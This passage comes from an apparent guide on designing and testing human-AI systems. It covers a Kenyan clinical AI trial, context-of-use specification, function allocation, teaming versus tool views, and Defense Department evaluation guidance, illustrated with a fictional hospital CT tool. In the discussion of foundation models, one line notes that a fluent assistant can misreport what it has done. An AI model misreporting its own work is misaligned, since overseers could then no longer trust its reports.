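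Early versions of the tool raised too many red alerts about gaps in a patient's history. The missing details were medically reasonable to ask for, but to record them all, Penda's clinicians would have had to drastically change how they wrote notes, so Penda relaxed the threshold. The team also added a green tick, because without one clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.

Some problems appeared only in the clinics. Staff who shadowed clinicians at every site found that simultaneous requests had slowed the software, and engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians were also writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, too late for advice to help. Penda coached them to write during the visit. This changed the context of use to suit the tool, which can be reasonable but asks a lot of staff.

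To measure the tool's effect, Penda randomly gave it to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics between January and April 2025. The analysis covered nearly 40,000 visits by 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which group a visit belonged to, rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main period, which began in March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

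Results were worse in the first month, when clinicians received training but no further encouragement. At the start, 35% to 40% of their visits ended with a red alert unresolved, a rate similar to that of the comparison group, whose alerts the software logged but did not display. That month, an infant with low oxygen died after the tool had produced several red alerts. Nobody could establish whether the clinician saw them, because alerts were not yet reliably visible.

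Penda then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they ranked against their peers. The unresolved share fell to 20%, while the comparison group's stayed at about 40%. The reduction in treatment errors was 13% in the main period, compared with a statistically uncertain 4% in the first month.

Korom and colleagues take this as evidence for active rollout. Active rollout probably helped, but Penda also fixed the tool's speed problems and adjusted the prompts in the first month, and the study can't separate those effects. The physicians rated errors from written records, and the tool encouraged longer notes, so part of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis. Visits with the tool were also longer, with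 a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0 without it.

A later randomised trial of the same tool, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics and had less encouraging results. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of other patients. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes, and consultations took a median of 11 minutes in both groups.

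Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. Penda had put unusual effort into fitting the tool to its clinics, which improved use and records. Any benefit to patients within two weeks was too small for the trial to detect.

### Writing the description

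The team has to record what it learns in a document that designers and testers can use. *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski, 2025) builds on a method that separates a context specification, which records why a system is needed, from specifications of what it must do and how. The method also assigns roles and sets milestones for approving each document. The paper's sample context entry for a hiring tool is that it "must comply with EU AI Act requirements". This is a real constraint, but it gives a designer no information about the recruiters. A team can check whether an entry is useful by asking if the design would change were the entry different.

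The table describes the CT tool's context of use. Many entries adapt the radiology example by Gaube and colleagues, and the local details come from the fictional hospital. The last column lists signs that an entry is out of date.

| Element | Description | Signs of change |
|---|---|---|
| Users | One radiologist at night, a larger team by day, and an outside company for some scans after midnight. Emergency doctors and neurosurgeons act on the reports. | A new outsourcing contract; more trainees on nights |
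| Task | Read emergency head scans, report any bleed and phone urgent findings through. The tool moves suspected bleeds up the queue. The radiologist diagnoses and signs. | Doctors start acting on flags before the report arrives |
| Equipment | Two scanners, the image archive and the worklist. The tool returns a result within three minutes. | A new scanner or scan setting; a software update; slower results |
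| Surroundings | A dark room, about ten calls an hour and pressure to report quickly. | Longer queues; more interruptions |
| Organisation | Radiologists may override any output. The clinical safety officer may suspend the tool. | The officer's post falls vacant; managers tighten reporting targets |
| Limits of operation | Adults only. The tool is unreliable after recent surgery and on scans with movement or streaks from dense bone. It misses faint bleeds and can mistake calcium deposits for blood. | More scans of these kinds; overrides that cluster in one group of patients |

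When a team sets the tool's limits, it also needs to decide what happens to a scan that the tool can't handle, as the Thai clinics discovered. The hospital could label the scan "not analysed" and have a radiologist judge its urgency from the referral. If the software left it unflagged, a patient whose movement had spoiled the scan might wait behind people whom the tool had flagged by mistake.

### Noticing that the context has shifted

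After release, someone has to keep comparing the context-of-use description with what happens in the department. Gaube and colleagues suggest weekly or monthly reviews, with extra ones after incidents and software updates. Reviewers would look at alert rates, clusters of overrides, IT requests, processing times and reporting times. Incomplete logs can mislead them, and averages can hide clinically important errors.

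The National Academies committee recommended a repository where users record strange behaviour, along with processes for tracking software changes and deciding when to retrain a model. It also thought the US Air Force should create a workforce to maintain its AI systems, as it has for aircraft.

Most of these signals are ambiguous. If the CT tool's alerts fall by a third, the hospital may be seeing fewer bleeds, or the tool may be missing more of them. To find out which, somebody has to read a sample of scans without relying on the tool.

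Google and its partners checked the eye-screening system in India by drawing random samples of images about once a quarter and having three ophthalmologists grade each one. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 4,537 patients at 45 sites between 2019 and 2023. The system detected 97.0% of severe cases and correctly cleared 96.4% of patients without severe disease.

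The system still rejected 20.9% of the images for retinopathy grading, while the ophthalmologists found only 13.1% ungradable. Among patients over 60, about a third of the images were ungradable, so an ageing population could make the system less useful without any change in its accuracy. The accuracy figures also leave out ungradable images and those on which the three graders could not agree, so the system may do worse on hard cases.

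Random sampling can be slow to reveal a problem. The samples contained 146 severe cases over more than four years, so a single quarter would have contained too few to expose a modest drop in detection. For the CT tool, the hospital could add a more targeted check by looking up the tool's result on the first scan of every patient whose bleed was later confirmed by another scan or an operation.

Dashboards are also poor at detecting changes in habit. After six months without incident, radiologists might start leaving unflagged scans until the end of the shift. Reporting times would eventually show the change, but a colleague who sat in on one night shift would probably notice it sooner. So the hospital should repeat some of the original observation, particularly after installing a new scanner or a major update.

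### When nobody knows the uses in advance

To establish the context of use, a developer has to know what the system is for, but companies now sell general-purpose models that other organisations build into many kinds of products. In *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*, Liao and Xiao (2023) argue that evaluators should therefore assess how far such models meet human needs in their eventual uses. However, a developer can't observe a clinic that hasn't yet decided to use its model, which leaves open whether the developer or the organisation that deploys the model is responsible for analysing the context.

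Penda's case supports having the deployer do most of the work of establishing the context of use. AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model. Penda supplied the context in the prompt, without retraining the model. The prompt described Penda's clinics, summarised relevant clinical guidelines and gave examples of problems that deserved a red alert. Only an organisation with access to the clinics could have learned that advice comes too late when the patient is already at the pharmacy.

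But a deployer can correct only the gaps it knows about. Some clinicians complained that AI Consult overlooked locally available drugs and Kenyan guidelines. Agweyu and colleagues warn that most training data for such models come from high-income health systems. The developer is much better placed to know what the data contain and when an update is likely to change the model's behaviour. Few clinics have Penda's resources, which included an in-house quality team and electronic records dating back to 2017. If deployers have to do all the work, many will probably skip it.

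Sometimes people use an AI system directly, as when they ask a chatbot medical questions. The developer is then also the deployer, and nobody else is in a position to study the users. Good laboratory results may not carry over to this kind of use. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes chatbots that identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the lab. Volunteers who used them got worse results than with a Google search, because of how the volunteers wrote their prompts.

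A fair division of the work would depend on what each party can find out. The deployer should study its own site, write the description of the context of use and check it after release. The developer should disclose which uses and groups of people it has tested, describe known failures and give notice before it changes the model. The developer's duty should grow after release, because it can then learn what people use the model for. A company that knows many of its users ask about symptoms can study how they ask, even if it did not design the model as a medical product.

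## How is work divided between people and the machine, and is the machine a teammate?

Once the hospital knows how its radiologists work, it has to decide which parts of the work the CT tool will do. Human-factors researchers call this decision *function allocation*. For decades they approached it by comparing what people and machines do well. Many now think this comparison misses the most important thing, which is how people and machines change each other's work.

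### Lists of what each does better

The best-known comparison of what people and machines do well is a list of eleven statements in a 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the list in full. Fitts and nine co-authors thought people were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts of information for a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. They thought the machines of the day were better at responding quickly and forcefully, doing repetitive tasks, storing information briefly, reasoning deductively (including calculating) and doing many things at once.

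Read literally, the list implies that designers should automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to the operator. People later called such comparisons MABA-MABA lists, short for "men are better at, machines are better at".

Since 1951, several entries have moved from the human list to the machine list. Computers now store far more than anyone can remember, and the CT tool is possible because software can now perceive patterns in images. Fitts's group expected something like this, and warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". They also recognised that cost, training and the need to maintain skills might affect the division of work. Smith's 2022 list of human strengths belongs to the same tradition.

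Later, in 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank replaced the choice between person and machine with a scale of ten levels of automation, which *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) sets out in a table. At level 1 the person does everything up to handing the job to the computer to carry out. At level 5 the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 10 the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone.

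The CT tool works at two different levels of the scale. It moves a suspected bleed up the queue and shows the change afterwards, which is level 7. For the diagnosis, it only offers a suggestion that the radiologist need not follow, which is level 3. The scale is useful for noticing that difference, but the hospital can't use it to decide which level to choose. Tsamados and colleagues point out that there is no proper guidance on applying the scale to different contexts, and that Sheridan never intended it as a guideline.

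### The objection that automation changes the work

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject the whole approach of dividing work by list. Using a list means assuming that a machine can take over one part of a job without changing the others. They argue that "the real effects of automation are qualitative", because people change their skills and routines to suit the machine. A more refined list would not help, because it would still treat the work as a fixed set of parts.

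The CT tool takes over only the sorting of the queue, but this changes the radiologist's work. The radiologist now starts the night with a run of flagged scans, then reads the rest knowing that the tool found nothing in them. An emergency doctor who has seen a flag may phone to ask why the report mentions no bleed. A list of tasks based on the old job would not include this new work.

De Winter and Dodou defend the list. They argue that it captures the main pattern in automation: people automate a function when a machine outperforms them at it. The list is also simple and general, while researchers have tried many of its more elaborate successors only in laboratories. One successor times the messages on a car's display by calculating the driver's mental workload from age, speed and the curve of the road. De Winter and Dodou doubt that such calculations would work in real traffic.

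However, De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory that explains past allocation decisions, and they say it is not meant to guide engineering. That makes it of little use to a development team, because a theory may correctly predict that hospitals will automate the sorting of scans without helping anyone do it well. Practitioners have used the list as a method anyway. De Winter and Dodou cite a 1997 review which found that the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique for allocating functions.

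Dekker and Woods want designers to ask instead, "How do we make them get along together?" This is a better question, but the old one remains, because somebody still has to decide whether the CT tool may reorder the queue. *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024), a paper on teams of people and autonomous agents, takes a middle position. It draws on a 2019 review by Roth and colleagues, who concluded that allocation means exploring the trade-offs between alternatives.

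The hospital has at least three alternatives. The tool could move suspected bleeds up the queue, which saves the most time but changes the order in which the radiologist sees everything else. It could mark them without moving them, which leaves the order to the radiologist but helps only if somebody looks at the list. Or it could show nothing until the radiologist has written a report and then flag any disagreement, which saves no time but keeps the radiologist's first reading independent of the tool.

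The choice can also vary during the day, which researchers call *dynamic allocation*. The idea grew partly out of frustration with lists that assigned each task to either a person or a machine. The hospital might let the tool reorder the queue at night, when one radiologist covers everything, but only mark scans during the day. The drawback is that staff would have to know which mode was running.

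### Who can do it, and who can help?

Coactive design is a method for working out the details of such arrangements. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) explain in *The fundamental principle of coactive design* that designers of systems with people and software agents must attend to how the participants depend on one another. The group, based mainly at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition and Delft University of Technology, developed this principle into a full method in *Coactive Design* (2014).

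The central tool is an interdependence analysis, which a team does by filling in a table. The team breaks the job into subtasks and lists the abilities each one requires. It then judges whether each person and machine could do the subtask alone, do it but not fully reliably, contribute but need help, or not do it at all.

Next, the team considers whether anyone else could support the performer. Their help may be essential, it may make the work more reliable or efficient, or it may not be possible. This step is the main advance on a MABA-MABA list, which has no entry for a performer who could manage alone but would do better with help.

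Finally, the team works out what each combination requires of the design. A supporter can't help without seeing how the work is going (*observability*). People can plan their work with a partner only if they can foresee what it will do (*predictability*), and they need a way to redirect it when they have information it lacks (*directability*). These requirements apply in both directions, so the machine may also need information about the person and a way to request help.

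The table applies a simplified version to the fictional hospital.

| Subtask | Who can do it | Who can support it | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put scans in order of urgency | The tool, quickly but unreliably after surgery or when the patient has moved. The radiologist, reliably but slowly. | The emergency doctor, who has seen the patient | The worklist shows which scans the tool moved. The tool follows a fixed rule for moving them. The radiologist can restore the old order. |
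| Find a faint bleed | The radiologist, usually. The tool often misses them. | The tool, as a second look after the first reading | The tool marks the exact region. Staff know which bleeds it tends to miss. The radiologist chooses when the marks appear. |
| Tell blood from calcium | The radiologist | A colleague on call. The tool can't help. | The colleague can open the same image at once and has agreed hours. The radiologist can dismiss the tool's mark and record why. |
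| Phone an urgent finding through | The radiologist | The tool, by listing calls that nobody has recorded | The list is visible to the whole shift. Reminders come at a set interval. The radiologist can postpone one. |

The hospital can read along the rows to see where it depends on one person. If only the night radiologist can tell blood from calcium, and no colleague is on call, nobody can catch a mistake until morning. A telephone rota would fix that, but a more accurate tool might not. In the fourth row, by contrast, the tool can't make the judgement, so a MABA-MABA list would give the task to the radiologist and leave out a cheap and useful form of support.

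The ratings are still judgements, and a software update could make them outdated. Reading a scan is also harder to divide into parts than a task like getting a robot to open a door. A radiologist may notice a faint bleed because they looked closely at a calcium deposit next to it, and listing the two in separate rows leaves out that connection.

### MITRE's method

An interdependence analysis depends on knowing what people need to see and control. *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018), written at MITRE with the Air Force Research Laboratory, gives the most detailed instructions for finding this out. McDermott and colleagues had noticed that designers of working systems rarely used the plentiful published guidance on teaming, so they condensed the research into a long list of general requirements. They also described three steps for adapting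 these to a particular system: interviewing experts, coding the interview notes and writing requirements.

The team interviews people who have recently done the job or trained others to do it. McDermott and colleagues set a minimum of three to five interviews per role, so that one person's experience doesn't distort the result. If the hospital counts radiologists, emergency doctors, neurosurgeons and outside readers as four roles, it needs at least twelve interviews. At the recommended 90 minutes each, these take 18 hours, not counting analysis.

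The first half hour covers background. The interviewer describes the planned system, asks for the person's three to five main tasks and finds out which are mentally hardest. The interviewer also asks about existing automation, listening for differences between how its designers meant it to be used and how people actually use it. There may be time for a story about a difficult incident.

The remaining hour is an adapted *knowledge audit*, an established technique for drawing out short, concrete examples of expert decisions. Good questions include what subtle signs an experienced person notices when things are going wrong, and when the person was last confused about what a system was doing. Another is what people would *not* want a robot colleague, such as C-3PO from *Star Wars*, to do.

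McDermott and colleagues advise interviewers to reassure people that the system will not replace them. This may help people speak freely, but a hospital should say this only if management has decided not to replace them. A radiologist who doubts the promise has a motive to exaggerate how much of the job needs a human.

The team codes its notes by sorting the statements in them into ten themes. Each statement gets no more than two or three themes, and the analyst keeps enough of the surrounding conversation for the statement to make sense later. The themes also organise the general requirements. The table pairs each with a question about the CT tool.

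| Theme | Meaning | Question for the CT tool |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | People can see what the machine is doing and how far it has got | Has it finished with this scan? |
| Predictability | People can foresee what it will do | Which scans will it move? |
| Directing attention | It points people to what matters while they can still act | Should an alert interrupt a phone call? |
| Exploring the solution space | People and machine compare several possible answers | Can it suggest that a bright spot might be calcium? |
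| Adaptability | Both can cope with the unexpected | What happens when the image archive fails? |
| Directability | People can redirect, stop or override it | Can the radiologist put a scan back in its old place? |
| Calibrated trust | People know when to rely on it and when to check | Does it warn that a patient has had recent surgery? |
| Common ground | Both have a current picture of the goals and the situation | Can staff tell it that a bleed is already known? |
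| Information presentation | People can take in the display easily | Is the mark legible in a dark room? |
| Design process | Designers study the work and test ideas with users | Have the night staff tried a prototype? |

Design process rarely comes up in interviews, because it concerns how developers work and varies little between fields. The other themes overlap a good deal. For instance, it is hard to calibrate trust in a machine whose actions nobody can observe.

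Several people can code the same interview notes, but McDermott and colleagues don't think a development team usually needs to measure how closely the coders agree, as formal research would. Skipping this check saves time, but two analysts could derive different requirements from the same interviews. For a medical tool, it would be worth having a second person code at least a few of the interviews.

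To write requirements, the team can start with a general one and use the interviews to make it specific. For an autonomous telescope, the general requirement that an operator be able to redirect the machine's tasks became controls for changing the scan pattern and for intervening when the telescope starts to close its dome. Alternatively, the team can group similar quotations from the interviews and write a short "user story" for each group, saying who wants what and why. User stories preserve the reasons but are harder to test than requirements.

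The general requirements are a starting point, and some contradict each other. Several keep the machine permanently subordinate to the operator, but under another, designers should consider giving it final authority over some time-critical decisions. The guide illustrates why with Auto-GCAS, an aircraft system that pulls the plane up by itself when it is about to hit the ground. It acts without the pilot's permission, but the pilot can see exactly when it will act because two chevrons on the display move towards each other and the manoeuvre begins when they touch.

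### From an answer to a test

Suppose an interviewer asks a night radiologist what the CT tool should report while it works. The radiologist replies, "When I get off the phone and a scan has no mark, I can't tell if the tool found nothing or hasn't processed it yet."

The team codes this under observability and calibrated trust. It also finds a matching general requirement, that the machine provide information about its status and progress. A user story might read: "As a night radiologist, I want to see whether the tool has finished with each scan, so that I don't mistake an unread scan for a clear one." Designers could agree with this and still build different things, so the team makes it more exact:

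- The worklist shall show one of four labels beside every emergency head scan: waiting, flagged, no flag, or not analysed.
- The label shall change within ten seconds of a change in the tool's status.
- After a two-minute phone call, a radiologist shall be able to give the status of at least 19 out of 20 scans within one minute, without opening any of them.

An engineer can check the first two from the software's logs. The third has to be tested with radiologists, because the complaint was about what a person can tell after an interruption. A correct label in tiny grey type would pass the first two checks and fail the third. The hospital chooses the numbers and should be able to explain them. For example, it might pick one minute because the next call usually comes soon after.

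The tool could pass all three and still do harm. Radiologists might take "no flag" as reassurance and read those scans less carefully, which would be dangerous with a tool that misses faint bleeds. The team could change the wording or hide the label until after the first reading. To find out whether either works, it would need a different kind of test that measures how well the radiologist and the tool perform together.

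McDermott and colleagues also offer a set of questions for reviewing an existing design. They tried the questions in July 2017 on Advanced IMPACT, a prototype for controlling several unmanned vehicles. Users could follow the system's progress on a green bar that described its current step. But when the system started an action on its own, it gave no reason, and the operator had to investigate. Vehicles with failed sensors carried on until somebody noticed.

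In the trial, answers to the written questionnaire grew shorter and less useful towards the end, so the authors now recommend asking the questions in person. The results suggest that the themes can expose specific, fixable defects, but they don't show whether an ordinary usability review would have found the same ones.

### Tools under human control

MITRE calls the machine a "partner" throughout. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces the dispute over whether designers should think of machines this way to two computing pioneers. In 1960 J.C.R. Licklider hoped that people would think with a computer as they do with a colleague whose skills complement their own. Two years later Douglas Engelbart described the computer as one part of a system for increasing human ability, along with language, methods and training.

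The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman is the best-known critic of the teammate idea. In 1997 he debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, who wanted software agents to take the initiative based on a user's interests. Shneiderman continues the argument in his essay *Human-Centered AI* (2021), which has the same title as the SEI white paper. He predicts that future technologies are more likely to be "supertools and active appliances" than teammates, partners or collaborators.

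The main reason is that people are responsible for what happens when they use a machine, so they have to be able to anticipate what it will do. Shneiderman thinks this is easiest when the objects and actions are visible on a screen and a person chooses among them. Designs that imitate a friend or colleague emphasize the wrong thing, because computers have no emotions and can't take the blame.

This position allows a great deal of automation. Tong describes a grid on which Shneiderman plots human control and computer automation separately, so a system can score highly on both. A digital camera, for example, contains plenty of AI, but the user still decides what picture to take.

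A hospital that took this view would give the CT tool no name, voice or chat window. Radiologists might adjust its sensitivity with a slider that shows how many of tonight's scans the tool would flag at each setting. They could preview a reordered queue before accepting it. The tool would keep an activity log, like an aircraft's flight recorder, so staff could reconstruct an error or a near miss. Shneiderman would also prefer controls that make explanations unnecessary over explanations after the event.

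But controls take effort to use. A radiologist who gets ten calls an hour may never touch the slider, or may turn it down on a busy night to get rid of alerts. The hospital would need to decide who may change the setting. Some machines, such as Auto-GCAS, are also valuable because they act before a person could.

The prediction has also held up less well than the argument. Tsamados and colleagues observe that people now operate foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, mainly through written prompts. Many people now work with AI by conversing with it. But conversing with AI doesn't change who is responsible for the result, so Shneiderman's concern still applies.

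### A team defined by coordination

Researchers who favour the word "teammate" mostly use it to describe how the work is organised. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) aims to make machines "function less like tools and more like teammates" by designing for interdependence. To meet that standard, a machine has to let others see what it is doing, behave predictably and accept direction, but it need not have feelings or deserve blame.

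This answers part of Shneiderman's objection. A good human teammate is often someone others can interrupt and correct, and the MITRE guide's requirements for teaming include the power to stop and override the machine. The guide also states that people are ultimately accountable for how the system performs. On paper, its "partner" is under as much human control as Shneiderman's supertool.

Some researchers think that coordination isn't enough to make a machine a teammate. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023), a review from Johns Hopkins and Northeastern universities, starts from a standard definition of a team as two or more *people* who work interdependently towards a common goal. The review argues that people recognise one another as persons and that machines can't. A machine also has nothing to lose. If the CT tool misses a bleed, the harm falls on the patient, who may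 die, and the radiologist, who may face an inquiry.

They conclude that words such as "trust" lose part of their meaning when engineers apply them to machines, and that judgement should stay with those who can be harmed. They doubt that banning such words would work, so they want designers to be explicit about what the words leave out. Their disagreement with Johnson's group is therefore smaller than it first appears, since the two groups could probably agree on controls for the CT tool while disagreeing about what to call the tool.

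The name can still affect how people behave. The same review describes an experiment by Walliser and colleagues in which participants worked with either a person or an autonomous system. Some treated the other party as a collaborator, while others directed it like a tool. Those who collaborated sent significantly more messages about the task, and they sent as many to the machine as to a person, but they sent acknowledgements and comments on performance only to people.

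More messages improve the work only if the machine can use them. A radiologist who thinks of the CT tool as a teammate might want to tell it that a patient had surgery last week. A design based on teaming would allow that and show that the tool had taken the information into account. If the tool has no such input, calling it a teammate encourages people to expect something it can't do.

The teaming view also gives the machine more initiative. Several of MITRE's general requirements call for it to detect when the operator is overloaded, judge whether this is a good moment to interrupt and adjust its behaviour. For example, the CT tool might hold back a low-probability alert while the radiologist is on the phone. Under Shneiderman's approach, the radiologist would control this with a visible switch. Delaying alerts automatically saves effort but makes the tool less predictable, because the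 same scan could produce an alert immediately or five minutes later. Developers could reduce this problem by setting a fixed limit on the delay and showing that an alert is waiting.

### Supervision or teaming for general-purpose models

The choice may depend on the kind of machine. Tsamados and colleagues compare teaming with *supervisory control*, the traditional approach in which a person plans the task, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. They focus on defence, but their reasoning also applies to other high-risk work.

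They argue that supervision is poorly suited to foundation models. A model produces too much output, too quickly, for a person to check it all. It is also poor at recognising what it can't do. The same request can lead to different answers, so a supervisor has trouble telling what counts as abnormal. A display that showed everything relevant would overwhelm the person watching it. People who feel they have little influence also tend to monitor less well.

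Supervision is mostly "negative control", in their terms, because the person steps in to correct something. They want "positive control", in which people shape the work as it goes along. They list four requirements for it:

- **Shared understanding:** the person and the machine have compatible pictures of the task, their roles and their limitations.
- **Communication:** each can report a change, a doubt or a malfunction in time for the other to react.
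- **Commitment:** each sticks to an agreed action when others are relying on it, which also makes a deviation easier to spot.
- **Conventions:** habits and expectations build up over repeated work together.

Suppose the hospital replaces its CT tool with a general-purpose assistant that reads the scan, searches the patient's history and drafts the report. Under supervision, the radiologist would receive a finished draft and approve or correct it. Under teaming, the two would first settle which of them compares the scan with earlier ones. The assistant would point out any doubtful region before writing its conclusion and always end with a list of what it hadn't examined. The radiologist would make several small decisions instead of judging the whole report at once.

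That seems a better way to keep a radiologist engaged, but teaming also needs a machine whose behaviour people can anticipate. Tsamados and colleagues reject supervision largely because foundation models are unpredictable, which weakens the argument for teaming too. They acknowledge that shared understanding is arguably the hardest requirement for these models to meet. Models have become much better at reasoning and planning since 2024, which helps with part of the problem, but a fluent assistant can still give a misleading account of what it has done.

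The evidence was also thin. Tsamados and colleagues cite O'Neill and colleagues' review of 76 experiments on human-machine teams, most of which took place in laboratories with simulations or computer games. They add that much of that research was about how to improve task performance, not how to keep control. They present teaming as a hypothesis that needs testing, and think supervision could become the main approach again if developers turned to more predictable kinds of AI.

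There is little reason to give up supervision of the original CT tool, since it does one narrow job and produces the same kind of output every time. Even the general-purpose assistant would need someone outside the team, such as the clinical safety officer, who can suspend it, because a radiologist who has spent months developing conventions with the assistant may be the last to notice that it has got worse.

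### The machine as a working dog

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes a third model, in which the person is the machine's *handler* rather than its user or an equal teammate. Wood compares the machine to a working animal, especially a military dog. A dog is opaque and can act against its handler's wishes, yet people trust trained dogs when lives are at stake. Wood developed the idea mainly for warfare, but also with medicine in mind.

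On this account, trust comes more from familiarity than from transparency. A dog's owner may trust it more than an animal psychologist would, despite knowing less about why it behaves as it does. Pilots and tank commanders likewise learn to sense that something is wrong with a vehicle before they can say what. Explanations can add to this knowledge, but Wood warns that they can also give handlers a false sense of security that dulls their instincts.

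Under this model, handlers are involved at every stage of a system's life. While developers are training the system, handlers see its mistakes and try to trick or break it. When it is in use, they decide whether conditions are suitable and are responsible for the outcome, as a dog's handler is when taking off the muzzle. Afterwards, they help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining.

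Wood explains where the comparison with dogs fails. One dog's mistake affects one place, but a fault in networked software can spread across many machines. Dogs make mistakes out of fear or excitement, while AI systems fail because of bad data, programming errors or deliberate interference, so handlers need to look for different signs. Affection for a machine is also dangerous. One soldier reportedly ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a bomb-disposal robot, even though the robot was there to keep soldiers safe.

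Wood argues that handlers should treat the system *as if* it were a collaborator, whether or not it is really an agent, because someone who regards an unpredictable system as a simple tool may not watch it closely enough. Shneiderman, by contrast, fears that talk of partners will blur people's sense of responsibility. Wood relies on argument and analogy, but experiments are needed to determine which of them is right about users' attitudes.

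Unlike the tool and teammate views, the handler model would change the hospital's staffing more than what appears on the screen. A few designated radiologists would work with the vendor before installation, collect scans that the tool misreads and teach their colleagues how it tends to behave. They would have the authority to take it off the queue when conditions don't suit it, such as during the first week with a new scanner.

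This is harder with the CT tool than with a dog for two reasons. First, handlers need feedback to develop instinct, and a radiologist may never learn about a faint bleed that both they and the tool missed. To provide that feedback, the hospital would have to show handlers confirmed misses every month. Second, the vendor trains the model without the handlers and can replace it overnight, which would leave them responsible for a system they no longer know. A contract could let handlers try each new version on their collection of difficult scans before it goes into use.

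## How is a human-machine team tested?

The hospital has to test the radiologist and the CT tool together to find out whether the night radiologist would catch a new version's mistakes. That depends on how the alerts look, how often the phone rings and how much the radiologist has come to rely on the tool. The handlers' collection of difficult scans could show only whether the new version has got worse.

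Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, observe that testing has instead concentrated on the performance and reliability of the technical product and neglected how it fits in with its operators. According to *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College, checking reliability works reasonably well for systems that classify objects, but less well for those that generate plans or recommend actions under uncertainty. The CT tool classifies, so the hospital should measure its accuracy. But the radiologist makes the diagnosis, and the tool's accuracy is a poor guide to how good that diagnosis will be.

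### The Defense Department's guidance

In April 2024, the department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), since renamed, produced guidance on this problem, *Human Systems Integration Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Capabilities*. The guidance is one of four testing frameworks that CDAO (2024) announced the following month. The others cover the model, its integration with other systems, and operational testing.

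Under the guidance, a person and a machine are a team only if they share a goal, affect the same situation, and coordinate with each other. *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021), a briefing for the Pentagon's operational test office, had earlier used the same three conditions. If a person searches one part of a conflict zone while a robot searches another, and neither adjusts to the other, they are not a team.

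The definition of a team affects how much testing is necessary. Wojton and colleagues think existing methods work well for people who use tools. For a team, testers also have to measure the interaction, because they can't predict how a team will perform from what they know about its members. The CT tool is a borderline case because it shares the radiologist's goal and changes the queue but hardly coordinates with the radiologist. The hospital should still test the interaction, since the tool changes the order in which the radiologist works.

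In the briefing's main example, a drone looks for survivors in a collapsed building, a robot pulls them out and a medic treats them. Testers could judge from the number of survivors whether the mission succeeded, but not whether the medic had been making up for a badly planned search. Wojton and colleagues therefore sort their measures into capability (what the members bring), interaction (how they work together) and performance (what results). They warn that a team can get a good result even when one member does badly. On a quiet night, a radiologist might find every bleed that the CT tool missed, and the hospital would record a perfect score without learning how well the two would do on a busy night.

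The 2024 guidance has 13 concepts for testers to consider. The briefing has an even longer list of measures, with definitions, and four of them are especially useful for the CT tool:

- **Situation awareness:** whether the radiologist knows what is going on. Testers could pause a session, blank the screen and ask which scans the tool has not yet processed.
- **Workload:** how much capacity the radiologist has left. Testers could raise the number of simulated phone calls until the radiologist starts to miss alerts.
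- **Trust:** whether the radiologist relies on the tool, and whether that reliance is justified for the scan in question.
- **Role clarity and adaptability:** whether everyone knows their job and can change it when necessary. Testers could disconnect the image archive and watch who takes charge of the queue.

Wojton and colleagues also want testers to examine how the machine contributes to each measure. If a late alert causes the radiologist to overlook a bleed, for example, the testers need to know what the software was doing at the time.

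The guidance favours testing with representative users over hand-picked crews. For the hospital, this rules out the tool's handlers, who are the most obvious volunteers. They know its weaknesses better than anyone else on the staff, so their results would be better than those of typical users. A fairer sample would include trainees, ordinary night staff and the outside company's readers, tested during their normal working hours.

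Testers should also combine evidence from behaviour, surveys and interviews. Suppose the software's logs show that a radiologist dismisses most alerts within two seconds, which looks like distrust. In a survey, the same radiologist reports high trust in the tool but complains about the workload. An interviewer then learns that the alert covers part of the image, so the radiologist closes it to see the scan. Moving the alert would fix this problem, which a training course on trusting the tool would not address.

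### What has extended the guidance since

The department has published several further documents, which appear to add to the April 2024 guidance more than they replace it. They follow the long-standing military division between developmental and operational testing. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes developmental testing as helping engineers with the design and verifying that a system meets its technical specifications, while operational testing concerns tactics and how people will use the system.

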